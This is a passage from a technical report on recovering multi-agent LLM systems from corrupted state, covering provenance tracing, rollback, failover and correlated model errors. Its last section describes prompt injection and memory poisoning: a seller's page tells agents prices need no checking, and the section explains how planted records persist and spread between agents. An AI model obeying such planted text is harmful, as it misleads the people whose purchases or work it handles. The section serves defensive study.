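Two assumptions in this theory don't fit language-model agents well. One is that a failed process stops, but an agent that misreads a price keeps working. The recovery line, which is the latest consistent state, may therefore still be wrong. Checkpoint C, for example, is consistent but contains the wrong price.

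The other assumption, needed for recovery from message logs, is that a process will behave exactly the same way if it gets the same inputs in the same order. A language model may respond differently to the same inputs, so a harness has to store a message to reproduce it exactly.

The theory can also be stricter than necessary. In the domino example, the planner's request was sound, and the planner would presumably repeat it. The research agent had to roll back only because the method tracks who sent messages to whom, not what the messages contained. Tracking individual results allows a smaller repair.

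### Tracing what came from a wrong record

Elnozahy and colleagues describe finding the recovery line with a graph search. The nodes are checkpoints, and arrows show which ones depend on which. The search marks the failed states and everything the arrows lead to, then takes each process's last unmarked checkpoint. The same search works on individual results if the harness records their provenance. In the purchasing system, the record might contain these links:

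- seller's page → price record
- seller's page → delivery time
- price record and request for 200 items → $100 estimate
- $100 estimate and $300 budget → approval
- approval and price record → order
- delivery time → delivery date in the planner's schedule

From the price record, the arrows lead to the estimate, the approval and the order. The harness withdraws these and keeps the delivery time and date. The research agent reads the price again, and the planner calculates $1,000 and rejects the purchase. (The seller's own copy of the order is an external effect and needs separate handling.)

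When a source file changes, software build tools use a record of dependencies to rebuild only the files that the change affects. Many agent systems lack such a record, and *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) argues that their developers tend either to reuse outdated results or to rerun everything.

An error in the shared record does not affect agents that read the record before the error entered it, so *Airlock* (2026) counts only uses that came after the source was contaminated. If the operator knows only a symptom, such as the refused payment, Airlock first searches backwards for a short list of possible causes and then traces forwards.

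A result that depends on a wrong record can still be justified. If the planner had a valid quote from the seller as well as the misread page, its estimate might stand. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks for independent support before discarding anything. It traces everything derived from a faulty memory, keeps results that also cite an unaffected source, and deactivates the unsupported memories. It then repeats only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

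On 150 test cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose what to repair, and it used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when agents later reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% when the language model chose what to repair. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method recomputes.

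Two of the method's rules can leave errors in place. The method keeps a result if at least one of its sources is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of the result. For example, if the planner had looked up the $300 budget in an accounts system, the method could keep the approval because of that lookup, even though it doesn't confirm the price. The method also leaves some derived memories active if they don't repeat a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number or date, so a note that "this seller is very cheap" could remain.

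*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on preventing agents from using affected items. Its system withdraws everything derived from the changed source before it starts any repairs. It returns a rebuilt item to use only if that item and the repaired items it depends on have passed validation.

In tests, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to agents. MemoRepair left none, but that result follows from its design if the provenance is complete, as the experiment assumed. Replacing the withdrawn items was harder. After corrections to tool-use records, MemoRepair produced valid replacements for 45.1% of the items it had some way to repair. Attempting every possible repair raised this only to 48.8%, and MemoRepair did 57% as much repair work as that approach.

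### Where tracing fails

A graph search finds only the links recorded in the graph. A harness's records show which messages it put in an agent's context, but usually not which of them the model relied on. If the source of a bad result is unclear, *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) treats every untrusted message the agent could see as suspect. It then builds the next context only from approved material, such as the original task and verified claims. This can discard sound messages, but it doesn't require knowing how the model used each one.

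Software can also try to infer missing links. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a method called StateGraph scored 61.7 out of 100 at recovering the links in 50 test cases, on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. Affected items are harder to find the further they are from the original change. Zep/Graphiti, an existing memory system, scored 67.4 for items one step away but 34.6 for items three or more steps away.

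Summaries that mix correct and incorrect information pose a different problem. Suppose a shared summary reads, "The seller charges $5 per box and delivers in three days," but the price is wrong. Deleting the summary removes the error but also loses the delivery time. *MemTX* (2026) withdraws the whole summary and rebuilds it from the sources that remain valid, which works if the harness still has those sources and recorded which ones the summary was based on. In tests with planted instructions, *memorywire* (2026) found that no automatic procedure could clean records in which a bad instruction was embedded in legitimate content. Its recovery tool sets those records aside for a person to review.

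Some dependencies don't appear in the agents' records. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) lists shared prompts, model updates and hidden database queries among them. Where such gaps may exist, a harness can require a fresh check of everything produced before a change, though this means rechecking a lot of sound work.

Once tracing has identified the corrupted records, the harness still has to stop agents from using them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a failure in which a memory system marks a record as invalid but retrieval ignores the mark. Deleting a record immediately can destroy the only evidence of where the error went. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating affected records and saving their history before deleting anything.

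It is unclear how well tracing works with a real system's incomplete records. *PACMI* (2026), which tested a similar method using links supplied by annotators, calls a test with missing and incorrect links "the decisive missing experiment". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that most existing systems can't produce a limited list of the decisions a bad record affected.

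### DART: when a local rollback is safe

A harness can also check for orphans before it rolls anything back. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be out of date, the harness can easily rerun the first subtask, but the invitations may refer to a time that is no longer on the list.

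DART works in four steps:

1. It identifies the exact subtask that failed. If the same kind of subtask ran several times, it must identify the particular occurrence.
2. It decides which points in that subtask are suitable for recovery. At such a point, the subtask must have completed a meaningful piece of work, and returning there must not reopen unrelated work or cross a forbidden effect.
3. It links checkpoints to those points and to the start of the subtask.
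4. It restores the latest checkpoint that passes two further checks. No other subtask may have used the affected output in work it has already committed to, and the rollback must not cross an effect that the developers have ruled out reversing.

If any step fails, DART blocks the local rollback and reruns the whole task. It therefore avoids creating orphaned results, but it doesn't repair them.

Yang and colleagues tested DART by causing visible failures at chosen points in navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. The table shows median results for cases where the choice of checkpoint mattered because the agent had already committed to some of its work.

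| Task | Whole-task rerun | DART |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 actions repeated, 25.8 seconds | 1 action, 2.5 seconds |
| Scheduling | 29 actions repeated, 34.7 seconds | 1 action, 1.1 seconds |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 actions repeated, 21.2 seconds | 2 actions, 2.1 seconds |

Both methods succeeded in all of these cases, while returning to the start of the failed subtask never worked. In one scheduling case, the final display step failed after the agent had submitted the schedule. DART could restore a checkpoint from after the submission and repeat only the last action. In more ordinary cases, DART repeated as many actions as simpler local restores did, so its extra checks mattered mainly when other work had already gone ahead.

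The comparison with LangGraph is less clear-cut. A restore built on LangGraph never succeeded in one group of scheduling cases that DART handled, but it succeeded with all five model families in another scheduling test. DART's success rate fell to 80% with a GPT model on one navigation case.

In a wider review of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 local rollbacks and blocked 12. It blocked seven because of effects and five because other subtasks had used the output. The review found no unsafe rollbacks and no unnecessary blocks, although it used the team's own specifications and no independent annotators. When the researchers switched off the check for committed work in one scheduling case, DART allowed a rollback that invalidated a second time slot and the final schedule.

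DART would not find the wrong price in the purchasing system, because it handles only failures that the harness can observe. The refused payment would make the buyer appear to be the source of the failure. If an operator reported the price lookup as the failed step, DART would detect that the planner had already used its output, block the local rollback and rerun the whole system. That would let the research agent read the price again, but it would also repeat work that was correct. Developers also have to define suitable recovery points and permitted effects for each kind of subtask.

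### Dittany: repairing the affected work and keeping the rest

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to repair affected work without a full rerun. Before the agents start, Dittany uses the application's code and the user's request to list the results the task needs, the conditions each must meet, and which results depend on which. It checks results as they arrive, using ordinary software for things like arithmetic and a language model for meaning.

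When a check fails, Dittany first determines whether the agent already has the inputs it needs. If so, Dittany corrects or repeats that one action. If not, it adds new subtasks or changes unfinished ones. When Dittany finds that an accepted result is no longer valid, it also reassesses completed work that used that result and keeps the results that still meet their conditions.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a family trip that has a $3,000 budget. One agent returns a list of hotels and transport that is cut off partway through, so Dittany reruns that agent with the same inputs. Another agent then combines $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport, for a total that is $600 over budget. No hotel on the list is both suitable and cheap enough, so choosing from it again would not help. Dittany keeps the route and transport, adds a new search for lodging, and finds a place for $1,980, which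 brings the cost of the trip down to $2,700.

Sun and colleagues tested 30 open-source applications on 300 tasks each, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The applications completed 84.8% of tasks correctly with Dittany, compared with 58.0% without a recovery method. They completed 63.5% with Reflexion and 58.2% when they returned to successively earlier checkpoints. The table shows the results for partial versions of Dittany, with estimated token use.

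| Version | Tasks correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 58.0% | 318 million |
| Repair single actions only | 52.5% | 326 million |
| Repair the plan only | 69.2% | 451 million |
| Full Dittany | 84.8% | 375 million |

Repairing only single actions, which is close to what an ordinary retry does, gave worse results than leaving the applications alone. Some of the loss may come from false alarms that led Dittany to change sound work, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Single-action repairs were useful when combined with changes to the plan, because they handled small faults using fewer resources.

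Dittany's benefits varied across applications. In a stock analysis application, it raised the success rate from 2.7% to 98.7%, mainly because it could calculate a required figure that the agents had left out. Accuracy fell in four of the 30 applications, and Dittany failed 431 tasks that the original applications had completed correctly. Reflexion did better than Dittany on the LangGraph applications, at 86.2% against 77.3%.

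Dittany also depends on the conditions it checks. In the purchasing system, it would probably check that the total is under $300. The wrong price passes that test because 20 boxes at $5 cost $100. To catch the error, Dittany would need another check that compares the price record with the seller's page. Without one, it could accept the price as sound and keep it during later repairs.

### DoVer: testing a suspected cause

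If no check has found the wrong record, someone has to guess where the error began. A plausible guess can easily be wrong, so *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests it by changing the suspected step and running the system again.

DoVer splits the log of a failed run into trials, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan. A language model identifies the step in each trial that is the suspected cause of the failure, and DoVer uses this diagnosis to write a corrected instruction or plan. It restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction, and runs the system from there three times. If at least two runs succeed, it counts the diagnosis as validated. If the agents follow the correction in at least two runs but make little or no progress, it counts the diagnosis as refuted. When the agents don't follow the correction, the test is usually inconclusive.

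The table gives Ma and colleagues' results. The GSMPlus mathematics problems had no human-written solution steps with which to measure partial progress.

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
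| GSMPlus | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The systems ran on GPT-4o, an old model now, so current models may follow corrections more reliably. Some tests were inconclusive because the agents lacked a necessary tool. In one run, DoVer told the web-surfing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for jumping to the bottom and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

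In another case, the test showed that the model's explanation was wrong. The explanation was that the web surfer agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, it did, and the task still failed.

Human judgement is not always a reliable alternative. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels for 29 GAIA failures in Who&When, which also supplied the labels used to check the study of 95 failed runs. They considered 14 of the 29 uncertain, often because the agents had tried several approaches and made a different mistake in each.

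A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edited step caused the original failure. The correction may include a helpful hint, or the agents may do better by chance. Several different corrections can also fix the same run. This may not matter much for repair, but an operator deciding which stored records to withdraw needs to know the actual source of the error.

In the purchasing system, DoVer might tell the research agent to check whether $5 is the price of one item or a box. If the planner then rejected the purchase, that would support the explanation. DoVer would have to run this test without placing real orders. It would also need a way to recognise rejection as the right outcome, because an office usually doesn't have known answers like those in the benchmarks.

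### Checks that can find the bad record

A wrong record is easier to catch before other agents use it. In the purchasing system, the planner could reopen the seller's page before approving the order. Looking up the price again could repeat the first mistake, so the planner could instead use the page to answer a specific question, such as "Does $5 buy one item or ten?" If checking every accepted result this way caught four out of five errors, the 67% ceiling for the earlier 20-step run would rise to about 92%.

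The source may also have changed or disappeared by then. A saved copy of the page lets the planner check what the research agent saw, while the live page shows whether the price is still current. Checking both may be worthwhile before an expensive or irreversible action.

The harness can also refuse to store a claim that has no source, which should block many invented claims but not the misread price. It has to check that the source exists. It shouldn't require a quotation for every claim, because some, like the planner's estimate, are calculations. For calculations, it can store links to the inputs instead.

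Recording sources also helps with removing corrupted records later. In memorywire's test with planted content, deleting records that came from untrusted sources scored 0.64 on a measure of recovery, the best of seven procedures. Software that looked for suspicious wording scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing, because the false statements looked ordinary.

An independent reviewer can compare a record with its evidence. The reviewer needs the seller's page, because the price record, the estimate and the approval all agree with one another. The reviewer also has to act early enough. When Ma and colleagues had a language model critique the final answer using the full log, it fixed none of 26 failed GAIA runs, whether it rewrote the answer itself or gave the agents feedback and another round of work. They suggest that by the end of a run, too much irrelevant material separates the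 original error from the answer.

Checking applications as they ran, Dittany detected 79% of the runs that contained failures and raised false alarms in about 12% of those that didn't. In applications built with the HelloAgents framework, it never raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the failures. In those built with CrewAI, it caught 91% of failures, but about a third of its alarms were false. The full system, including repairs, used 18% more tokens than the applications alone.

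These figures cover many kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a reviewer would notice a misread price. Checking the price should be fairly easy before the planner uses the record, because the reviewer only has to compare one line with one page. If the check happens after the approval, the harness also has to find and withdraw the estimate, the approval and the order.

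## Switching to another model or provider

Unlike resets and repairs, which change what an agent reads on its next attempt, failover usually changes only the model. If the purchasing system ran its buyer again on a different company's model, the new model would receive the same wrong price and approval, and it would probably place the same order.

Most systems would not switch models in this case, because failover responds to errors from the service that runs the model. Here that service worked, and the refusal came from the payment service.

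### What triggers a switch

Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes failover in Agentforce, the company's product for building agents. When a request to an OpenAI model fails with a server-side error or an HTTP status of 401, 403 or 404, Agentforce sends it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure service. If at least 40% of OpenAI requests fail within 60 seconds, Agentforce sends all of them to Azure and returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if the service has recovered. LangGraph's default rule doesn't retry after those three statuses, but a second provider has its own credentials and addresses, so switching providers might work when resending the request to the first would not.

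OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, first tries any other account the operator has with the same provider, then moves to the next model on the operator's list, according to its *Model failover* page. Rate limits, overloaded servers, timeouts, failed logins and billing problems can trigger this. After a rate limit or similar error, OpenClaw waits 30 seconds before using that account again, rising to five minutes if the failures continue. If the user has explicitly chosen a model, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of answering with a different model.

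Some errors don't trigger a switch. When the context is too long, OpenClaw shortens it. It usually reports a malformed request to the user.

A provider's safety filter can also reject a request. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes refusals by the model itself from blocks by separate safety classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the API can retry it on Claude Opus 4.8 if the developer has enabled fallback. For some categories of refusal, Anthropic recommends no fallback, and the request remains refused.

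None of these triggers depends on whether a reply is true.

### What the second model receives

The second model normally receives the same context as the first, and Anthropic's billing encourages this. After a refusal, a developer can get a discount on having a second model process the same text. On its Bedrock service, AWS grants the discount only if the instructions, messages and tools exactly match those in the refused request. The developer may add the first model's partial output, and the second model then continues from where the first stopped.

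That rule suits a sound request that a filter has blocked, but it also makes a developer who corrects an error in the messages before retrying pay full price.

Salesforce adjusts how many turns of a conversation it passes to the new model. Passing fewer turns might drop an error, but it might also drop the $300 limit. Working files, shared memory and other agents' outputs are outside the request, so a failover doesn't change them. OpenClaw saves the new model choice before the retry begins, and if the retry fails, it undoes only that choice. Its documentation contrasts this with saving and restoring the whole session.

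### Faults that a switch can cure

Failover works well for outages and rate limits, which affect one provider and don't depend on the content of the work. It can also help when one provider's filter rejects a request that another would accept, as might have happened in the 26 Magentic-One runs that crashed on a content filter.

A different model can also make up for a weakness specific to the first. For example, Gemini 3 Pro lost far less accuracy than GPT-OSS-20B after reading a failed draft, so switching from GPT-OSS-20B to Gemini 3 Pro could help a retry succeed even with the failed attempt still in the context. Sending the request to the same model at another provider, as Agentforce does, would not have this benefit.

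But a stronger model can't supply the correct price, a budget limit that a summary dropped, or a file that an earlier agent overwrote. The second buyer might reopen the seller's page, but the first could have done that too.

### How shared state limits extra providers

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let c be the probability that the carried state is corrupt, h the chance that a provider fails when it is corrupt, and f the chance that a provider fails when it is sound. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that n providers all fail is:

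P(all fail) = c·h^n + (1 − c)·f^n

Suppose c is 0.1, h is 0.95 and f is 0.3. With three providers, the two terms are 0.1 × 0.857 and 0.9 × 0.027, which add up to 11.0%.

If the system rebuilds the state independently for every provider, each attempt fails with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.365, and all three fail with probability 0.365³, or 4.9%.

| Providers tried | All fail, shared state | All fail, state rebuilt each time | Chance that shared state is corrupt, if all have failed |
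|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 26% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 13.3% | 53% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 4.9% | 78% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 0.6% | 97% |

The last column is the most useful in practice. Corrupt state was 10% likely at the start, but after two failures it is the more likely explanation. At these rates, rebuilding the state once, before the third attempt, cuts the overall chance of failure from 11.0% to 6.3%.

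In the purchasing system, h is 1, so the chance of failure cannot fall below the chance that the price is wrong, no matter how many providers the operator adds. The formula also counts only failures that the harness detects.

The 4.9% figure is too low because rebuilt attempts are seldom independent. Each one usually reads the same seller's page under the same instructions, and a cache may return the same saved copy. Suppose half of the 10% comes from sources that would mislead every reader. The chance that all three rebuilt attempts fail then rises to 7.8%. If different models tend to make the same mistakes, the f^n term is also too small.

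### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

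Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They limited their claim to this application and did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

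In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding products and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs that came from different products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

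Most of the failures came from the specification's test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The result depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are almost in a line.

### Whether different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined shared mistakes in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and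 architectures.

Accuracy can make this kind of comparison misleading, since two good models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they actually agree on 87%, their similarity is about 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

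Shared mistakes also appear in open-ended judgements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. It contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

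*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a way to put shared mistakes into the calculation. It gives model j a score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is a factor shared by all the models, which can represent how easy the question is, and ξ_j is the model's own random variation. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold, and ρ sets how much the shared factor counts. If three models each fail 30% of the time, all three fail together 2.7% of the time when ρ is 0, but about 10% of the time when ρ is 0.5. Using that 10% in place of f^3 raises the failure rate with shared state from 11% to about 18%.

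### When a mixed team does better

Mixing models can still help a lot. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Most of that gain came from outvoting mistakes that few programs made. One program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, which suggests that almost all of them contained two programs with the same common fault.

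In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from a single model achieved 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

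Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure, which seems to conflict with the findings of Kim and Goel. But they compared which tests the programs failed, on problems of intermediate difficulty, while Kim and Goel each looked at whether models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Stronger coding models may avoid the simple mistakes that weaker ones share and still choose the same plausible wrong answer in an exam.

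Voting can also make results worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *RAL2M* (2026) also warns that several weaker models with similar errors can outvote a strong one.

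A panel's composition therefore matters more than its size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority decisions. Choosing judges from different model families did not consistently make their errors more independent.

Failover has an advantage over voting because it needs only one model to succeed. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the law questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. To benefit from a correct answer, a harness needs a check that can identify it. Software tests can often do this. Agreement between models is a poor substitute because models can make the same mistake.

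Using different models is therefore most useful when each can start from sound inputs, their weaknesses differ, and there is a way to check results other than whether the models agree. Having three models read the seller's page would probably catch a careless misreading. But if the page is confusing, all three might report $5 per box, and their agreement would make the wrong price seem more reliable to the planner.

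### Changing the model part-way through a task

In a failover, the second model often has to continue a conversation the first one began. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One model handled every turn except the last, which a second model handled. The baseline was the second model's score when it handled the whole conversation.

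In the first benchmark, CoQA, models answered ten questions about a passage. Switching models made a statistically significant difference for 16 of the 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano's answers than after its own, although the passage was still in its context. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of returning to the passage. If that is right, even a buyer with the seller's page in its context might keep the planner's price.

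In the second benchmark, Multi-IF, each of three turns added requirements such as a format or length, and the final score depended on meeting all of them. Eighteen of the 72 switches made a significant difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 8 percentage points when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano gained 13 when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gain may come from Claude Sonnet 4.5's better work in the early turns, which the score includes.

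Switching models improved results for some pairs and worsened them for others. The effect depends largely on what the first model leaves behind and how readily the second follows it. A formula with one number for the first model's influence and one for the second model's response explained 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The influence numbers were fairly similar across the two benchmarks, but the response numbers were not, so a fallback model that copes well with one kind of work may not cope with another.

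In these handovers, nothing had failed before the switch. The open-weight models that read failed drafts in the earlier experiment lost far more accuracy than any model did here.

Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a possible fallback model before relying on it, and recording which model wrote each turn. Without that record, a developer could attribute the second model's mistakes to the first. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, already records which model produced each reply when Anthropic's API switches models.

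### What a switch can break

Requests that work with one model may fail with another. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request forces the model to use a tool, although Claude Fable 5 accepts such requests. A harness that switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 after a temporary fault and resent such a request unchanged would make the fault permanent.

Switching models can also discard reasoning records. Anthropic's models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the harness sends back on later turns. The API preserves a Fable 5.1 block only for the model that produced it or a newer one, and only in the original conversation. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only two permitted fallbacks for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and both are older. After a switch to either one, the fallback model has Fable 5.1's conclusions without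 its reasoning.

The same restrictions make it harder to remove errors from a conversation's history. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many providers, notes that editing earlier turns invalidates the thinking blocks. On newer accounts, changing the system instructions or tools mid-conversation causes an error. To remove a wrong price from the conversation, a harness may therefore have to discard the thinking blocks or start a new conversation.

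The harness can also carry over an error status from one provider to another. Wu Long's *The 429 That Poisoned Every Fallback* describes a bug report from an OpenClaw user with three providers. The first, running GPT-5.4, returned a rate-limit error. OpenClaw then marked the second, DeepSeek, as failed with the same error and suspended it without sending it a request. The third, running Gemini Flash, worked normally.

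In that case the corrupted state was in the harness's records and was never passed to the models. It wastes one provider, so with the rates used earlier, a chain of three makes only two real attempts and fails 17% of the time instead of 11%.

OpenClaw's documentation describes a related hazard. If the harness chose a fallback model but hadn't yet saved that choice, another part of the program could read the old model from the saved session and switch the retry back to it before the fallback received anything. OpenClaw prevents this by saving the choice first. If the fallback then fails, OpenClaw undoes the choice only if the saved session still names that model, so that it doesn't overwrite a newer choice by the user.

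## Planted instructions and false memories that outlast a reset

The research agent misread the price by accident, so a clean restart had a fair chance of fixing the error. Now suppose the seller has added text to its web page telling software agents that the office has approved it as a seller and that its prices need no checking. Every agent that opens the page, including a restarted one, reads the same claim. An accidental error persists only because a harness happens to keep it, but the seller worded this claim so that an agent would store it, retrieve it during later purchases and act on it.

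Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent should treat only as information, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. It works because a model receives this material and its actual instructions as one text and can't reliably tell them apart.

Memory poisoning means putting false or harmful content into a store that agents read later. The content doesn't have to be an instruction. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted records of successful past work for an agent to use in later tasks, and they contrast this with ordinary prompt injection, which is transient. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes forged reasoning that makes an agent more likely to treat a check as already done, as the seller's claim would.

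Attackers have needed less and less access. *AgentPoison* (2024) placed a few malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) only sent the agent ordinary queries. The attack in *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) needs a single tool result, such as an email the agent opens. The planted memory then lies dormant until the user raises a sensitive topic.

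OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats planting corrupted information and spreading it as separate problems. In its list for agentic applications, OWASP (2025) describes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as reshaping behaviour long after the first interaction, and "Cascading Failures" as false signals passing through automated pipelines with growing impact. The seller's claim would begin as memory poisoning and become a cascading failure once the planner and buyer relied on it.

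Companies already try to plant lasting instructions in AI systems outside laboratories. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 attempts by 31 companies in a 60-day review of AI-related links in email. The count doesn't show how many succeeded.

### From a web page into other agents' work

When the research agent opens the seller's page, the planted claim enters its context as part of a tool result. If the harness then compacts the history, the summary may read "approved seller, no price check needed", without mentioning that the claim came from the seller. At the end of the job, the harness saves the summary to shared memory. A month later the planner handles another order from this seller, retrieves the record, skips the check and tells the buyer to go ahead. The buyer sees only the planner's message,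 not the page or the record.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, writes the cycle as two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_t is the memory after session t, τ_t is the record of what happened in that session, x_t is the user's request, and c_t is what the agent retrieves before it starts. U is how the memory system writes, and ρ is how it retrieves. The attacker in this benchmark can change only one tool result, which becomes part of τ_t and can affect later sessions only through U and ρ.

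The equations also show that if the agent reads the page during session t and the harness restarts that session before the final write, the claim never reaches M_t. Restarting session t+1 is too late, because the restarted session retrieves from the same M_t. Some harnesses let agents write to memory while they work, which leaves even less time for a restart.

Agents readily store planted content. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested four language models and several memory designs in 16 scenarios where the content arrived by email or calendar invitation. The agents stored it in 98% of cases on average. The researchers then sent a harmless request that could prompt the agent to retrieve the record. When agents did retrieve it, they acted on it in 60% of cases on average. Both figures are for agents with no active defence.

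An agent is less likely to be misled by a false memory if it can look up the truth. For a Stanford student project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at getting an agent to store and retrieve false memories. But the agent also had reliable tools, and it often answered correctly even after reading the false memory. Agents also corrected accidental errors far more often when they had something to check them against.

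In a multi-agent system, agents can also copy planted content to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gave one agent in each simulated group a single infected file, while every other file and memory started clean. It tracked whether the attacker's goal, and the instruction to pass it on, turned up in other agents' memories and in files they had written. The agents ran in OpenClaw on four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with attack text the researchers optimised for each model. Clearing the first agent's memory would leave any copies that other agents had made, and the first agent could be reinfected from a shared file.

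### What each kind of retry removes

In the table, first contact is the moment when an agent first reads the planted text.

| Kind of retry | Planted text in the context | Planted record in long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Resend | Stays | Stays |
| Continue | Stays | Stays |
| Resume | Stays if the latest checkpoint came after first contact | Stays, unless the checkpoint includes memory from before first contact |
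| Restart | Goes, until an agent retrieves the record or rereads the page | Stays, unless the harness clears it separately |
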